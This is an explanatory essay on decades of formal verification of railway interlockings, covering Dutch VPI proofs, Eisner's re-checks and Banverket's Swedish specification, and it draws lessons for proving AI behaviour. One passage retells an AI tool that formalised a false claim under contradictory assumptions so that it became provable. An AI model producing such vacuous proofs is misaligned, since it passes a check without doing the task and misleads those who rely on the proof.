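# What decades of formally verified railway interlocking teach about guaranteeing AI behaviour

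## What a railway interlocking does and what it means to prove one safe

A railway interlocking permits a train to move only when the route ahead is locked, correctly set and free of conflicting movements. A signaller requests a route, and the interlocking grants or refuses it. The first interlockings used steel bars, and new ones use software. Since about 1990, engineers have used computers to prove mathematically that a given interlocking can never produce certain dangerous situations, such as rails shifting under a moving train. This work is part of *formal methods*, which are mathematically rigorous ways of describing a system and checking the description. *Models for formal methods and tools* (ter Beek, 2025) summarises a literature survey that found 328 high-quality studies of formal methods on railways between 1989 and 2020, 79 of them with a co-author from industry.

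Several research groups now want proofs of this kind for AI systems. The railway record can show which parts of a proven guarantee hold over decades of physical operation and where accidents still happen, but not whether such proofs are achievable for AI. Interlockings are close to the easiest case, because most of their inputs are yes or no, the track layout stays fixed between rebuilds, and signalling engineers had written down their rules long before anyone wrote a program. Problems that arose even under these conditions deserve attention from anyone hoping to prove something about an AI system, while successes may owe a good deal to the easy conditions.

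### A small junction

*Signals* tell drivers to stop or to proceed. *Points*, which Americans call switches, are the movable rails that lead a train onto one track or another. *Track sections* are stretches of line with a detector that reports whether a train is on them. A *route* is a defined path from one signal to the next, which the interlocking reserves and locks for one train. Braine l'Alleud, a medium-sized Belgian station, has 32 routes, 12 signals, 17 track sections and 12 points, according to *Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016).

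In a simplified part of the example layout in *Why does it fail?* (Eriksson, 2026), a single line splits at one set of points into track 1 and track 2. A train on the single line is waiting at the entry signal to enter track 1. Another train, standing on track 2, is due to leave in the opposite direction, onto the single line. The arrival route needs the points set to the right, while the departure route needs them set to the left. If both trains had a green light, they could collide at the points.

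Eriksson defines a conflict as two different routes that share a piece of track. A route is safe to enter when the interlocking has locked it for a train movement, all its points are in the correct position, no other train occupies any part of it, and no other locked route overlaps it.

*Verification of railway interlocking systems* (Busard, Cappart and colleagues, 2015) describes the sequence by which a Belgian interlocking brings those conditions about. When the signaller requests the arrival route, the interlocking checks that no other route has reserved the points or track sections the route needs, and then commands the points to the right. The entry signal turns green only if the position that the points machinery reports matches the position the interlocking commanded. Once the arrival route is reserved, a request for the departure route fails at the first check.

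The interlocking releases a route in stages. The signal returns to red as soon as the train has passed it. When the whole train has cleared the points and stands on track 1, the interlocking unlocks the points, and the signaller can set the departure route. Waiting for the arriving train to finish its journey would be simpler, but it would delay the second train unnecessarily. With staged release, the order and timing of each step matter, because points unlocked one step too early can move under the last carriage.

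### From steel bars to site data

*A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) dates mechanical interlocking to 1843, relay interlocking to 1929 and computer interlocking to 1978. In a mechanical installation, the signaller pulled levers connected to a grid of steel bars, which blocked any lever that conflicted with one already pulled. Relay interlocking did the same job with relays, which are electrically operated switches, wired so that current could reach a green light only once every required contact had closed. In computer interlocking, the conditions became program text. Engineers can change the text without rewiring, and other programs can translate it into logic, which makes large-scale proof practical.

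A computer interlocking repeats one control cycle for as long as it runs. It reads its inputs (where trains are, how the points lie, what the signals show), computes its responses, and sends commands to the equipment. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes this cycle and the two layers of the main British system. The generic software is the same at every station, and the *application data*, which resemble a program in an ordinary programming language, adapt it to a particular station. A typical rule, paraphrased from Belgian data that use the British format, is that if the route is not already set and all its points are free to move where the route needs them, the interlocking marks the route as set, commands the points and locks them.

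Every station needs its own application data, which people prepare by hand, and one missing condition can be enough to cause an accident. Busard and colleagues planted faults in the data for Namêche, a small Belgian station. A wrong locking variable allowed points to move under a running train. A missing lock on one piece of a route let two trains collide. The researchers point out that a reviewer or a simulator session will easily catch a forgotten condition for a green signal, but errors that appear only when two commands coincide are much harder to find because nobody can test all the combinations.

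European railway standards grade safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), and interlockings belong to SIL 4, the highest. For software at that level, EN 50128 (2001) highly recommended formal methods, and its successor, EN 50716, still does.

### States, steps and invariants

A *state* is the value of every variable in the system at one instant: which routes are locked, how each set of points lies, which track sections hold a train. A *reachable state* is one the system can get into from its starting state. A *safety property* is a requirement that no reachable state contains a particular bad situation. At Namêche, Busard and colleagues required, among other things, that two trains never occupy the same position, that points never move while a train is on them, and that two named incompatible routes are never set together.

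Passengers care that trains don't collide, but Iliasov and colleagues consider this almost hopeless to prove in the strictest sense. Drivers occasionally misjudge their braking and pass a red signal, and some trains have to share a platform or couple together. The British work therefore proves that *signalling principles* hold. These are engineering rules, such as "points must not move while occupied", that experts have designed to keep the remaining risk acceptable.

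The obvious way to prove a safety property is to inspect every reachable state, but the number of states can grow too quickly for this to be practical. Each yes/no variable doubles the number of combinations, so $n$ variables give $2^n$ states. This growth is called *state explosion*. Namêche has 14 routes, 7 points and 7 track sections. With one variable for each, that makes $2^{28}$ combinations, about 268 million, which an ordinary computer can go through. The same count for Braine l'Alleud gives 61 variables and $2^{61}$ combinations, which would take a machine 73 years to inspect at a billion per second. The comparison is rough, because many combinations are unreachable and a real model also has many more variables, for locks and for trains.

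An *inductive invariant* makes it unnecessary to list the reachable states. It is a property that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves, so it holds in every state the system can reach. At the small junction, one such property is that the arrival route and the departure route are never both locked. Neither is locked at the start. Only the two steps that lock a route could break the property, and the rules allow each of them only while the other route is unlocked. That completes the proof, and another thousand variables elsewhere in the station would add almost nothing to it. The work grows with the number of properties times the number of possible steps. For a British interlocking, Iliasov and colleagues put it at roughly 50 times 10,000 small proofs, compared with some $2^{2000}$ potentially reachable states.

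A property can be true without being inductive. Suppose the rule for moving points checks that they are unlocked but does not check for a train. The points might still never move under a train, because the interlocking locks them before a train arrives and unlocks them only after it has gone. However, the step-by-step check starts from any state in which the property holds, including an impossible one where a train stands on unlocked points. From there the rule moves the points, and the tool reports a *false alarm*, a violation that cannot occur in the real system. The usual fix is to prove an additional property, here that the points are locked whenever a train stands on them, which rules out the impossible starting state. Real site data is prone to such alarms because, as Iliasov and colleagues explain, programmers saved once-scarce processing power by testing one condition and inferring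 others from it.

### Model checking, SAT solving and theorem proving

In *model checking*, the engineer supplies a finite model of the system and a property, and a tool automatically checks the property against every behaviour of the model. If the property fails, the tool returns a *counterexample*, a run of the system that ends in the bad situation. Some model checkers store large sets of states as compact diagrams, so they need not visit the states one by one. Using such a tool, Busard and colleagues checked 132 invariants of Namêche in under fifteen minutes. Seven properties in a richer logic took days, so they wrote their own algorithms. Compact storage delays state explosion but does not prevent it. Ter Beek and colleagues recount a systematic study which found that two leading model checkers could handle only small railway networks.

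*SAT solving* decides whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of values for its yes/no variables. To prove an interlocking safe, the engineer combines a description of the interlocking and its track with the *negation* of the safety property. If no choice of values makes the combination true, no unsafe case exists. The entry signal at the small junction shows how this works. Leaving out the terms that guard the far ends of the two tracks, Eriksson's logic for a green light is

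$$\text{green} = L \land \neg O \land P \land \big((\text{left} \land T_2) \lor (\text{right} \land T_1)\big)$$

where $L$ means that a route from this signal is locked, $O$ that an opposing route over the points is locked, and $P$, $T_1$ and $T_2$ that the points, track 1 and track 2 are clear of trains. The full logic is provably safe. When Eriksson deletes $T_1$, a solver finds a case with a green signal, the points to the right and a train on track 1.

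Modern solvers handle practical formulas efficiently, even those with several million variables. To check an inductive invariant in the same way, the engineer asks the solver for a state that satisfies the invariant and a step from it that breaks the invariant. A refinement called *k-induction* starts from several good states in a row, which excludes many impossible starting points. In October 2026, AI models at two companies found methods that solve a standard form of SAT in less than exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes one of them. These theoretical advances did not change practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the other algorithm, OpenAI's, is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

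*Theorem proving* derives a statement from axioms by rules of logic, with a program checking each step. It reasons about general statements, so it can handle enormous or even infinite numbers of states, but ter Beek notes that it has required users with deep knowledge. AI has reduced that need. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. A month later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented Claude's proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Proofs of that kind used to take experts years. Most of the railway work was done when expert labour was the main expense.

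### What a proof takes for granted

Ter Beek notes that all these methods share two limits. They verify a model of the system rather than the system itself, and they verify only the requirements that somebody stated. Claude's software proofs have similar limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a modelled processor and operating system.

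An interlocking proof depends more heavily on its *environment assumptions*, which are what it assumes about trains, wiring, sensors, hardware and people. The additional property from the false-alarm example, that points are locked whenever a train stands on them, holds only if trains enter at a green signal. A driver who passes a red signal can violate it even if the logic has no fault. Busard and colleagues explicitly assume that trains obey signals, and their model leaves out train speed and level crossings. Iliasov and colleagues prove only the computation, which is the middle stage of the control cycle. Separate safety cases cover the hardware and the wiring that connects it to the track. If a faulty wire makes an occupied section appear clear, the train there is in danger even though the proof remains valid.

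A *specification error* is a fault in what is proved, either because the property is wrong or missing or because it rests on a false assumption. Some of these errors are crude. Eriksson observes that forcing a signal to stay red would satisfy the safety condition but make the interlocking useless. Others are easy to miss, because contradictory assumptions can be used to prove anything. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) retells a case in which an AI tool had to formalise a deliberately false claim, that if $3^x = 5$ then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the right answer is 45). The tool made $x$ a natural number, and no natural number satisfies the first equation, so the false conclusion became provable. Using independent sources gives some protection against specification errors. Busard and colleagues built their model of train movements from the track layout rather than the application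 data, so that a mistake in the data would show up as a mismatch between the two.

### Learned controllers

A *learned controller* is a component whose decisions come from a model fitted to data, usually a neural network, rather than from written rules. A typical network computes its outputs from input numbers using additions, multiplications and a few simple nonlinear functions, so one can still write it as a formula and analyse it with a solver. In an interlocking, somebody put $T_1$ into the entry signal's logic for a reason, and if it goes missing, an engineer can find the gap and write the term back in. Training a network adjusts thousands or billions of numbers together until the outputs fit the examples, and no one writes a term that means "track 1 is clear". The property to be proved may also lack a precise definition. A signalling engineer can define an occupied track section by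 its detector's output, but nobody has a comparable definition, in terms of pixels, of a person standing on the line.

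## Hoorn-Kersenboogerd and Heerhugowaard: proving the logic of two Dutch stations

The interlocking at the Dutch station of Hoorn-Kersenboogerd runs a program very unlike a learned controller. The program is a long list of yes/no equations that the computer works through from top to bottom once a second. By the mid-1990s, researchers at Utrecht University were proving safety properties of this list by machine. Similar work followed on Heerhugowaard, a station with a much larger program.

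Groote, van Vlijmen and Koorn (1995), in *The safety guaranteeing system at station Hoorn-Kersenboogerd*, divide the station's control system into three layers. The top layer helps an operator schedule trains, and the bottom layer is the hardware that monitors and moves the equipment on the track. The middle layer is responsible for safety and checks whether the hardware can safely carry out each command from the top layer. This division keeps the proof small because the scheduling software can only send commands, so a proof that allows for every possible command doesn't need to describe that software.

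The middle layer runs on a Vital Processor Interlocking (VPI), a fail-safe computer made by the American company General Railway Signal. "Vital" is signalling jargon for safety-critical. Rutherford's *Fail-Safe Microprocessor Interlocking* describes the VPI as essentially a processor for Boolean logic, which works with yes/no values. Each Dutch station that uses a VPI has its own equations, and Straatman, de Jong and van Dijk conclude in *VPI Simulation Environment* (2002) that each station therefore needs its own exhaustive check.

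Groote's talk on software safety, *ERTMS en softwareveiligheid*, shows a few real equations for the lamps of signal 1254. The yellow lamp comes on if another equation has produced a request for yellow and the green lamp is off. The red lamp comes on exactly when green, yellow and their flashing versions are all off. If the rest of the program ever produced requests for green and yellow together, the signal would show green. Whether that green is safe depends on other parts of the program, so nobody can tell from the lamp equations alone. The program for Heerhugowaard has 2,000 lines, and Groote puts the number of states at $10^{1000}$.

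### One formula for the program and the criterion

A VPI holds its inputs fixed during each control cycle and computes every equation in order, without loops. One cycle therefore translates into a single logical formula that joins all the equations with "and". The formula needs separate names for old and new values, because an equation that uses a variable before the program has updated it gets the value from the previous cycle.

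The researchers write the safety criterion in the same logic. If $\Phi$ is the translated program and $\varphi$ the translated criterion, the formula to prove is

$$\Phi \to \varphi$$

If this is true for every choice of values, no cycle of the program can violate the criterion. Some criteria compare successive moments, such as where the points lay before and after. For these, Groote and Warners (1999), in *The Propositional Formula Checker HeerHugo*, join several copies of the program, one per cycle:

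$$(\Phi_0 \land \Phi_1 \land \dots \land \Phi_n) \to R$$

Here $R$ is the criterion. As in SAT solving, the prover works on the negation of the whole formula.

The formula does not fix the state of the station before the first of these cycles, so the values carried over into $\Phi_0$ can be anything, including combinations that never arise in operation. A proof therefore covers more states than it has to, as with an inductive invariant, and a failed proof may be a false alarm. But the formula stays short, because a criterion about two successive moments needs only two copies of the program, however long the station has been running.

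Somebody still has to write the criteria. Groote and colleagues sorted theirs into three categories, which they named STATIC, JUST and NEXT. Fokkink (1996), in *Safety Criteria For The Vital Processor Interlocking At Hoorn-Kersenboogerd*, formulated several classes of criteria against collisions and derailments, and checked instances of them for this station with Stålmarck's prover. Fokkink states them in terms of observable behaviour, so a signalling engineer can judge them without knowing the program's internal variables. Groote gives four of these requirements:

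- **Opposing signals:** Two signals directed at each other never both show green or yellow. Otherwise two trains could meet head-on.
- **Occupied track:** A signal that leads to an occupied track never shows green.
- **Points:** Points cannot move if a train is allowed to pass. Points that move under a train can derail it.
- **Signal sequence:** A red signal never follows a green one. This presumably means the next signal along the line, since a driver at full speed needs a yellow in between to brake in time.

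The requirement on opposing signals concerns a single moment, so one copy of the program is enough to check it. The requirement on points involves a change, so checking it takes two.

### Little Yard, worked by hand

The Utrecht group also wrote a miniature program called Little Yard, which is short enough to check on paper. *Using Symbolic Model Checking to Verify the Railway Stations of Hoorn-Kersenboogerd* (Eisner, 1999) reprinted it to show how to translate such programs for a different kind of tool.

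Eisner does not define the variables, so their meaning is a matter of inference. The outputs $A$, $B$ and $C$ look like three signals, with the operator's requests CmdA, CmdB and CmdC for them. $Pr$ and $Pn$ look like the commands that set a pair of points to "reverse" and "normal", the standard names for the two positions, and Cmdr looks like a request for reverse. $P$ is true once the input $I$ has been true for this cycle and the one before. $I$ could report a clear track, or points that have come to rest. With a subscript for the cycle, the other equations are:

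$$
\begin{aligned}
E_t &= \text{at least two of } A_{t-1},\, B_{t-1},\, C_{t-1}\\
Pr_t &= \neg A_{t-1} \land \neg B_{t-1} \land \neg C_{t-1} \land \text{Cmdr}_t\\
Pn_t &= \neg Pr_t\\
A_t &= \text{CmdA}_t \land \neg\text{CmdB}_t \land \neg\text{CmdC}_t \land \neg E_t \land P_t \land Pn_t\\
B_t &= \text{CmdB}_t \land \neg\text{CmdA}_t \land \neg\text{CmdC}_t \land \neg E_t \land P_t \land Pr_t\\
C_t &= \text{CmdC}_t \land \neg\text{CmdA}_t \land \neg\text{CmdB}_t \land \neg E_t \land P_t \land Pn_t
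\end{aligned}
$$

Signals $A$ and $B$ can never be lit in the same cycle, because $A$'s equation requires CmdB to be false and $B$'s requires it to be true. The points give a separate proof, because $A$ needs $Pn$, $B$ needs $Pr$, and $Pn$ is the negation of $Pr$. The property would still hold if a programmer forgot one of these two safeguards. Signals $A$ and $C$ have less protection. They both need the points at normal, so only the request terms prevent them from being lit together.

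The proof does not depend on earlier cycles, so it would hold even if the previous cycle had left all three signals lit. The variable $E$ handles that case by turning every signal off in the cycle after two have been lit together. The other equations already prevent two signals from being lit together, so $E$ looks like a precaution against faults outside the logic.

The points are different. Suppose the yard is idle, with the points at normal, and $P$ stays true throughout. The operator requests the reverse position and signal $B$ in every cycle from cycle 1 onwards.

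| | Cycle 0 | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Pr$ (points to reverse) | off | on | off | on |
| $Pn$ (points to normal) | on | off | on | off |
| Signal $B$ | dark | lit | dark | lit |

In cycle 1, $Pr$ comes on because no signal was lit in the previous cycle, and $B$ lights. In cycle 2, the equation for $Pr$ turns it off because $B$ was lit in cycle 1. $Pn$ then comes on automatically, which sends the points the other way, and $B$ goes dark because it needs $Pr$. By cycle 3, all signals are dark again, so the sequence restarts. The points command always changes in the cycle after $B$ lights, whatever the operator requests.

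If the letters mean what they appear to mean, Little Yard violates the requirement on points one second after it has told a driver to proceed. The cause is easy to find. The equation for $Pr$ stops the points from moving to reverse while any signal is lit, which is right for $A$ and $C$. However, the program has no way to leave the points where they are, because "not reverse" always means "normal". Replacing the equation with

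$$Pr_t = \neg A_{t-1} \land \neg C_{t-1} \land (B_{t-1} \lor \text{Cmdr}_t)$$

cures this fault. If $B$ is lit in one cycle, then $A$ and $C$ are dark in that cycle, so the points command stays at reverse in the next. The repaired program still isn't a usable interlocking. Once the signal has gone dark, the points follow Cmdr again, even if a train is standing on them. A real station's program has route locks and track detectors to prevent this.

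Little Yard is a teaching example, and it may have been simplified without regard to how the points behave. It still shows how little one proven property implies about another. The proof that $A$ and $B$ exclude each other is correct even if the program moves the points in front of a train.

### Stålmarck's method

The stations' programs required automated reasoning, so the Utrecht researchers used a prover based on a method that the Swedish logician Gunnar Stålmarck patented in 1989. *Two Strategies to Improve the Stålmarck Procedure* (Leonov and Davis, 2025) gives a short modern account of it. The method first breaks the formula into *triplets*, small pieces of the form $x \leftrightarrow (y \to z)$, with a new variable to name each intermediate result. It then applies a few simple rules to each triplet. For example, if $x$ is false, the implication $y \to z$ fails, so $y$ must be true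 and $z$ false. Each new value may trigger a rule in another triplet. If a variable ends up both true and false, the prover has found a contradiction.

The proof about $A$ and $B$ needs only this kind of propagation. The prover assumes that both are lit, works out what that requires of CmdB, and reaches the contradiction. When the simple rules produce nothing more, the prover applies what Stålmarck called the *dilemma rule*. Suppose it has established only that at least one of $A$ and $B$ is lit, which doesn't settle the value of either. The prover assumes that $A$ is lit, and the equation for $A$ makes $P$ true. It then assumes that $A$ is dark, so $B$ must be lit, and the equation for $B$ also makes $P$ true. Since $P$ is true either way, the prover keeps that fact and drops both assumptions. Groote and Warners believe that the success of Stålmarck's prover is due entirely to this rule.

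If single assumptions aren't enough, the prover makes further assumptions inside them. The number of levels it needs is the formula's *hardness class*, which affects the difficulty of the proof far more than the formula's length does. Groote and Warners estimate that a prover can easily handle a million variables in class 0, where the simple rules suffice, but may fail on a hundred in class 3. For a contradictory formula of size $|\Phi|$ in class $h$, the search takes at most on the order of $(3|\Phi|)^{2h+1}$ steps. This bound grows manageably with size when $h$ is small, and formulas from real applications were almost always in class 2 or below.

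Groote and Warners wrote their own prover based on the dilemma rule and named it HeerHugo after the stations. An earlier attempt had failed on the Heerhugowaard formulas using *binary decision diagrams*, which many model checkers use to store sets of states compactly. HeerHugo solved four of these formulas, with between 6,286 and 8,574 variables each, in 4 to 15 seconds. Four formulas for Hoorn-Kersenboogerd, with about 600 variables each, took a second each. HeerHugo solved all eight without making more than one assumption at a time.

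Two of the four Heerhugowaard formulas had a solution, which means the corresponding criteria failed. Groote and Warners don't describe what those criteria required, so their results don't show whether the failures mattered on the track.

The method mattered less than this record might suggest. Leonov and Davis observe that hardly anyone has developed it in 30 years, and their new implementation cannot compete with modern SAT solvers. Groote lists several ordinary SAT solvers alongside Stålmarck's prover and HeerHugo as tools for the same job, which takes a few seconds. The formulas seem to have been easy for almost any good solver of this type, and Eisner's experiment gives a reason.

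### Why large programs had short proofs

Eisner, of IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, re-checked both stations with RuleBase, IBM's model checker. RuleBase uses decision diagrams and can follow a system from its starting states, whereas the earlier proofs had covered only a cycle or two from an arbitrary state. After simplification, the model of Hoorn-Kersenboogerd had about 200 variables and Heerhugowaard's about 600. Eisner checked 47 formulas for the smaller station and four for the larger one, including some already known to be false.

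The results for Heerhugowaard were puzzling. Some formulas were easy to prove, while others exhausted the computer's memory. All of them concerned the same model, so the size of the station could not explain the difference.

To investigate it, Eisner ran the checks in several modes. One mode required a formula to hold in all states, even unreachable ones, and another only in reachable states. Other modes added simple invariants, which the tool proved separately and then assumed. The table gives a selection of Eisner's times, with each row covering a group of formulas.

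| Group | Result | All states | Reachable states only | All states, with invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoorn-Kersenboogerd, page10 | true | 115 s | 70 s | 29 s |
| Hoorn-Kersenboogerd, spoor1 | contains a false formula | 64 s | 766 s | 5 s |
| Hoorn-Kersenboogerd, page11 | true, with false alarms over all states | 423 s | 42,316 s | 37 s |
| Heerhugowaard, hh4 | true | 416 s | 287 s | 268 s |
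| Heerhugowaard, hh2 | false | 522 s | out of memory | 778 s |
| Heerhugowaard, hh5 | false | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |

This follows from how the tool checks a criterion such as "whenever $a$ holds, $b$ holds in the next cycle". It first computes the set of bad states, in which $a$ holds and some possible next state violates $b$. If there are none, the criterion is true and the tool stops after one backward step. Otherwise, it must check whether the station can reach a bad state. It computes the states that lead to a bad state, then the states that lead to those, and continues until it reaches a starting state or finds no new states. During this search, the diagrams can grow until they fill the memory.

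Eisner calls a model *robust* with respect to a formula if checking all states gives the same answer as checking only the reachable ones. In machine learning, "robust" usually means that small changes to an input don't change the output much. The models of the two stations were robust with respect to 47 of the 51 formulas. True formulas were quick to prove because, in nearly every case, no state, reachable or not, violated the formula.

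The four exceptions were all in the group page11. They held in every reachable state but failed in some unreachable ones, so checking all states produced false alarms. Confirming them by exploring the reachable states took nearly 12 hours. The tool confirmed them in 37 seconds using four simple invariants, which had taken nine seconds to prove and ruled out the unreachable states without a search.

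Eisner doesn't explain why railway programs are robust. One reason may be that, as in Little Yard, the equation for each signal tests the relevant conditions afresh in every cycle instead of relying on what must have happened earlier. Iliasov and colleagues found that British programmers often did the opposite. Not all interlockings with Boolean programs are robust either. Bryant (2023) reports in *Exploring the IC3 Algorithm to Improve the Siemens-Swansea Ladder Logic Verification Tool* that for 30 to 40% of about 240 groups of safety properties, a failed check could mean either a fault or a false alarm. Induction over several steps is another way to remove such false alarms.

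Robustness also explains why Stålmarck's method could handle these programs. Eisner learned from Fokkink that the earlier proofs had included only as many cycles as each criterion mentioned, and calculated that including enough cycles for a full search would have been hard. Heerhugowaard produces 4,789 triplets per cycle, and its longest counterexample from a real starting state took 124 cycles. Covering that many cycles would need 593,836 triplets, but the largest formula anyone had reported solving with the method had 350,000. Modern solvers can handle formulas of that size, but Eisner's broader warning still makes sense. Success on railway programs is weak evidence that a method will work on systems that aren't robust, which include most computer hardware.

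### Finding a counterexample

If a design is meant to be robust, the existence of a bad state is enough to show that a criterion fails. The tool can produce a short counterexample that begins in an arbitrary state. Eisner calls such a counterexample "bogus" because the station may never be in that state, but still considers it useful to someone who intended the design to be robust. An engineer who wants to know how the station could reach a bad state needs a run from a real starting state. Such runs were up to 126 cycles long, or about two minutes of operation.

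Eisner relied on *locality* to find these runs in the larger model. A model has this property if every false formula has a counterexample in which most inputs never change. Railway models should have it, because whether two trains collide should depend only on nearby tracks and signals. All the counterexamples in the experiment fitted this pattern.

The search works by trial and error. The engineer fixes half of the inputs at zero, simplifies the model and checks the formula again. If the formula appears to be true, the fixed inputs probably include one that the counterexample needs, so the engineer frees some and checks again. If the tool starts its long backward search, bad states still exist, and the engineer can fix more inputs. For hh5, which had exhausted the memory in every mode, ten rounds reduced 588 variables to 165, and the final run took 51 seconds. For hh2, seven rounds reduced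 594 variables to 189, and the run took about 40 minutes.

Locality helps to find faults but cannot prove their absence, because a formula that holds with half of its inputs fixed may fail when those inputs vary. It also depends on the physical layout of a railway, which gives an engineer good reason to expect a distant signal to be irrelevant. There is no such reason to expect that an arbitrary input to a neural network is irrelevant.

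### A formula that one prover accepted and another rejected

Eisner's results agreed with the earlier ones in every case but one. For one formula in the group page7 for Hoorn-Kersenboogerd, RuleBase returned false where Fokkink had reported true in 1995. Groote then re-ran the formula with the current version of the original tool and also got false. Holland RailConsult, which owned the station models, was still investigating when the paper appeared. Eisner concluded that safety-critical systems need at least two independent methods of formal verification.

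The formula also failed over the reachable states, so it was not one of the false alarms described above. This doesn't prove that trains were in danger. In the translation of Little Yard, the inputs can take any value in any cycle. If the same was true in the station models, the counterexample might need a sequence of detector readings that no real train could produce.

Eisner doesn't identify the cause of the earlier error. Since a newer version of the same tool gave the right answer, the cause was most likely a bug in the older version or a mistake in preparing its input, and probably not Stålmarck's method itself. The incident therefore supports using two independent programs as much as using two different methods. A second check is most valuable when the first result is "true", because a tool that wrongly reports a proof may leave nothing to examine, whereas one that wrongly reports a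 violation produces a counterexample that an engineer can examine and reject. Certified proof checking addresses the same weakness by having a separate program check each step of a written-out proof.

The two checks were also only partly independent. Eisner translated the programs again and used a different algorithm, so a repeated error in the reasoning was unlikely. However, Groote supplied the station models, most of the criteria came from the earlier work, and Fokkink supplied the invariants for Heerhugowaard. If the earlier researchers had left out a necessary criterion, as someone checking only the signals in Little Yard would, neither check would have revealed the danger. Manual checking also continued after the proofs. In 2002, Straatman and colleagues described a detailed manual check of the source code as one of two separate processes for validating a Dutch VPI.

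## Sweden: writing down everything a safe interlocking must do

The Dutch proofs covered only the criteria on their lists. In 1995 the Swedish National Rail Administration, Banverket, began work on a list that would ideally have no gaps. It gave the job to the Stockholm consultancy Logikkonsult, where Lars-Henrik Eriksson worked on the specification. Eriksson's *Specifying Railway Interlocking Requirements for Practical Use* describes the aim as a set of requirements that is both general and complete. "General" meant that the same rules would apply at any station, and to relays as well as software.

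Banverket wanted this for practical reasons. Its engineers approved new interlockings by reading the design documents. Eriksson and Johansson, in *Using formal methods for quality assurance of interlocking systems*, describe these reviews as slow, monotonous work for specialists who were hard to find, and add that it was very difficult to show that a review had covered everything.

### Concepts and requirements

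The specification has two parts. One defines concepts such as signals, routes and the connections between pieces of track, and the other uses these concepts to state the requirements. Eriksson and Fahlén report in *An Interlocking Specification Language* that, to their surprise, the requirements took little effort compared with the concepts. For example, one rule requires a distant signal, which gives drivers advance warning, to match the next main signal. Any signalling engineer can point to the next signal, but defining "the next signal" in logic was difficult and slow. Eriksson (1999) mentions in *Some technical aspects of an Interlocking Specification Language* that the order of signals along the track depends on how the points are set, which complicates the definition.

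Fredholm's *Using Formal Methods* prints the full specification, translated for the theorem prover PVS. The specification contains about a hundred axioms. Some are obvious safety rules, such as that an emergency stop sets every main signal to stop. Many others only describe what a railway is, for instance that no piece of track connects to itself and that no route runs sideways through a set of points from one branch to the other.

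### From a sentence to a station

One of the requirements is that if a set of points is part of a locked route, the points must be locked. Eriksson, Finnie and colleagues (2000), in *Formal Methods Strategy Study Report*, use a similar sentence to show how imprecise English can be. The word "a" appears twice with different meanings, because the rule applies to *every* set of points, but *one* locked route is enough to trigger it. Predicate logic, which can make statements about all objects of a kind, has separate symbols for the two:

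$$\forall p\,\big(\exists r\,(\text{locked}(r) \land \text{partOf}(p,r)) \to \text{pointsLocked}(p)\big)$$

Here $\forall p$ means "for every set of points $p$" and $\exists r$ means "there is some route $r$ such that".

Logic has pitfalls of its own. The formula in the strategy report lacks a closing bracket. A reader who adds it at the very end, which looks natural, gets a different rule:

$$\forall p\,\exists r\,\big(\text{locked}(r) \land \text{partOf}(p,r) \to \text{pointsLocked}(p)\big)$$

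An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so any unlocked route makes this formula true for every set of points. If a station had one unlocked route, all its points could be free to move and the formula would still hold. The formula is grammatically correct, and a prover would easily prove it.

To apply the correct rule to a station, the engineer adds a description of the track layout. Eriksson, in *Use of Domain Theories in Applied Formal Methods*, uses a passing loop as an example. A single line from the north splits at points 21 into tracks 1 and 2, which rejoin at points 22 in the south. Each of the eight routes takes its name from its first and last signals, and four of them cross points 21. The computer replaces "every" with a list joined by "and", replaces "some" with a list joined by "or", and drops whatever the layout already settles. For points 21, the result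 is

$$\text{locked}(21\text{–}31) \lor \text{locked}(21\text{–}33) \lor \text{locked}(32\text{–}42) \lor \text{locked}(34\text{–}42) \to \text{pointsLocked}(21)$$

The formula for points 22 is similar but uses the other four routes. Only yes/no variables remain, so a propositional prover can be used from here. The Swedish work used Stålmarck's prover, as the Dutch work had.

The translation program can itself contain mistakes. The Swedish manufacturer Adtranz Signal used a similar translator, and formal verification of the translator's core found one error (Eriksson, 1999, *Adtranz Signal's Formal Verification Process (2)*).

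Writing the station's formulas by hand would avoid the translator but is riskier. Two signals that lead into the same track must never both show green. Eriksson writes this rule out for signal 21, at the north end of the loop, and remarks that such formulas are slightly tricky. The printed formula seems to be wrong. It forbids green at both signal 21 and signal 22, at the south end, when both sets of points lie to the left or both to the right. But the trains enter from opposite ends, so one driver's left is the other's right, and those settings send the trains to different tracks. The formula allows both signals to be green when one set of points lies to the left and the other to the right, which brings the trains head-on. A model of a correct design later in the paper has the sides the right way round.

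The general specification avoids the problem by not mentioning left or right in this rule. The computer works out from the layout which routes conflict. A signal may show green only if a route from it is locked and no conflicting route is locked.

Most rules concern a single moment. One of these requires points with a train on them to be locked. A few rules compare two moments, and one of these requires locked points to keep the position they had a moment earlier. Neither rule alone forbids moving points under a train, but together they do. Eriksson and Johansson give the example of an interlocking that commands points 21 from right to left while a train is on them. If the interlocking has recorded the points as locked, it breaks the rule about keeping their position. If it hasn't, it breaks the rule that occupied points must be locked.

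The last step is to connect the specification's terms to the equipment. The specification treats a route as a set of track sections, but the relay interlocking that Eriksson studied represents it with two relays, one for the beginning and one for the end. Somebody has to write formulas that link the two, and a mistake in them can make a correct proof irrelevant. The prover then checks whether the requirements follow from the circuits, the layout and these formulas.

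### Brunna: a fault that reviewers had missed

The first case study was the relay interlocking at Brunna, a small station near Uppsala with two sets of points and about 80 relays in its safety-critical part. In what appears to be an early account of the same work, Eriksson reports that the formula for the circuits had about 1,000 logical operators, while the specification for this one yard was ten times as large, with about 10,000.

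The check took a few minutes and found a safety-critical design error. Eriksson and Fahlén explain that in some circumstances the interlocking could lock a route without a proper *overlap*, a stretch of track beyond the end of the route that stays free in case the train fails to stop in time. In the version of the requirement that Fredholm prints, a route is ready for a train only if its end is protected, meaning that an overlap is in place, the next route is locked and clear, or the route ends somewhere that never needs an overlap, such as a buffer stop.

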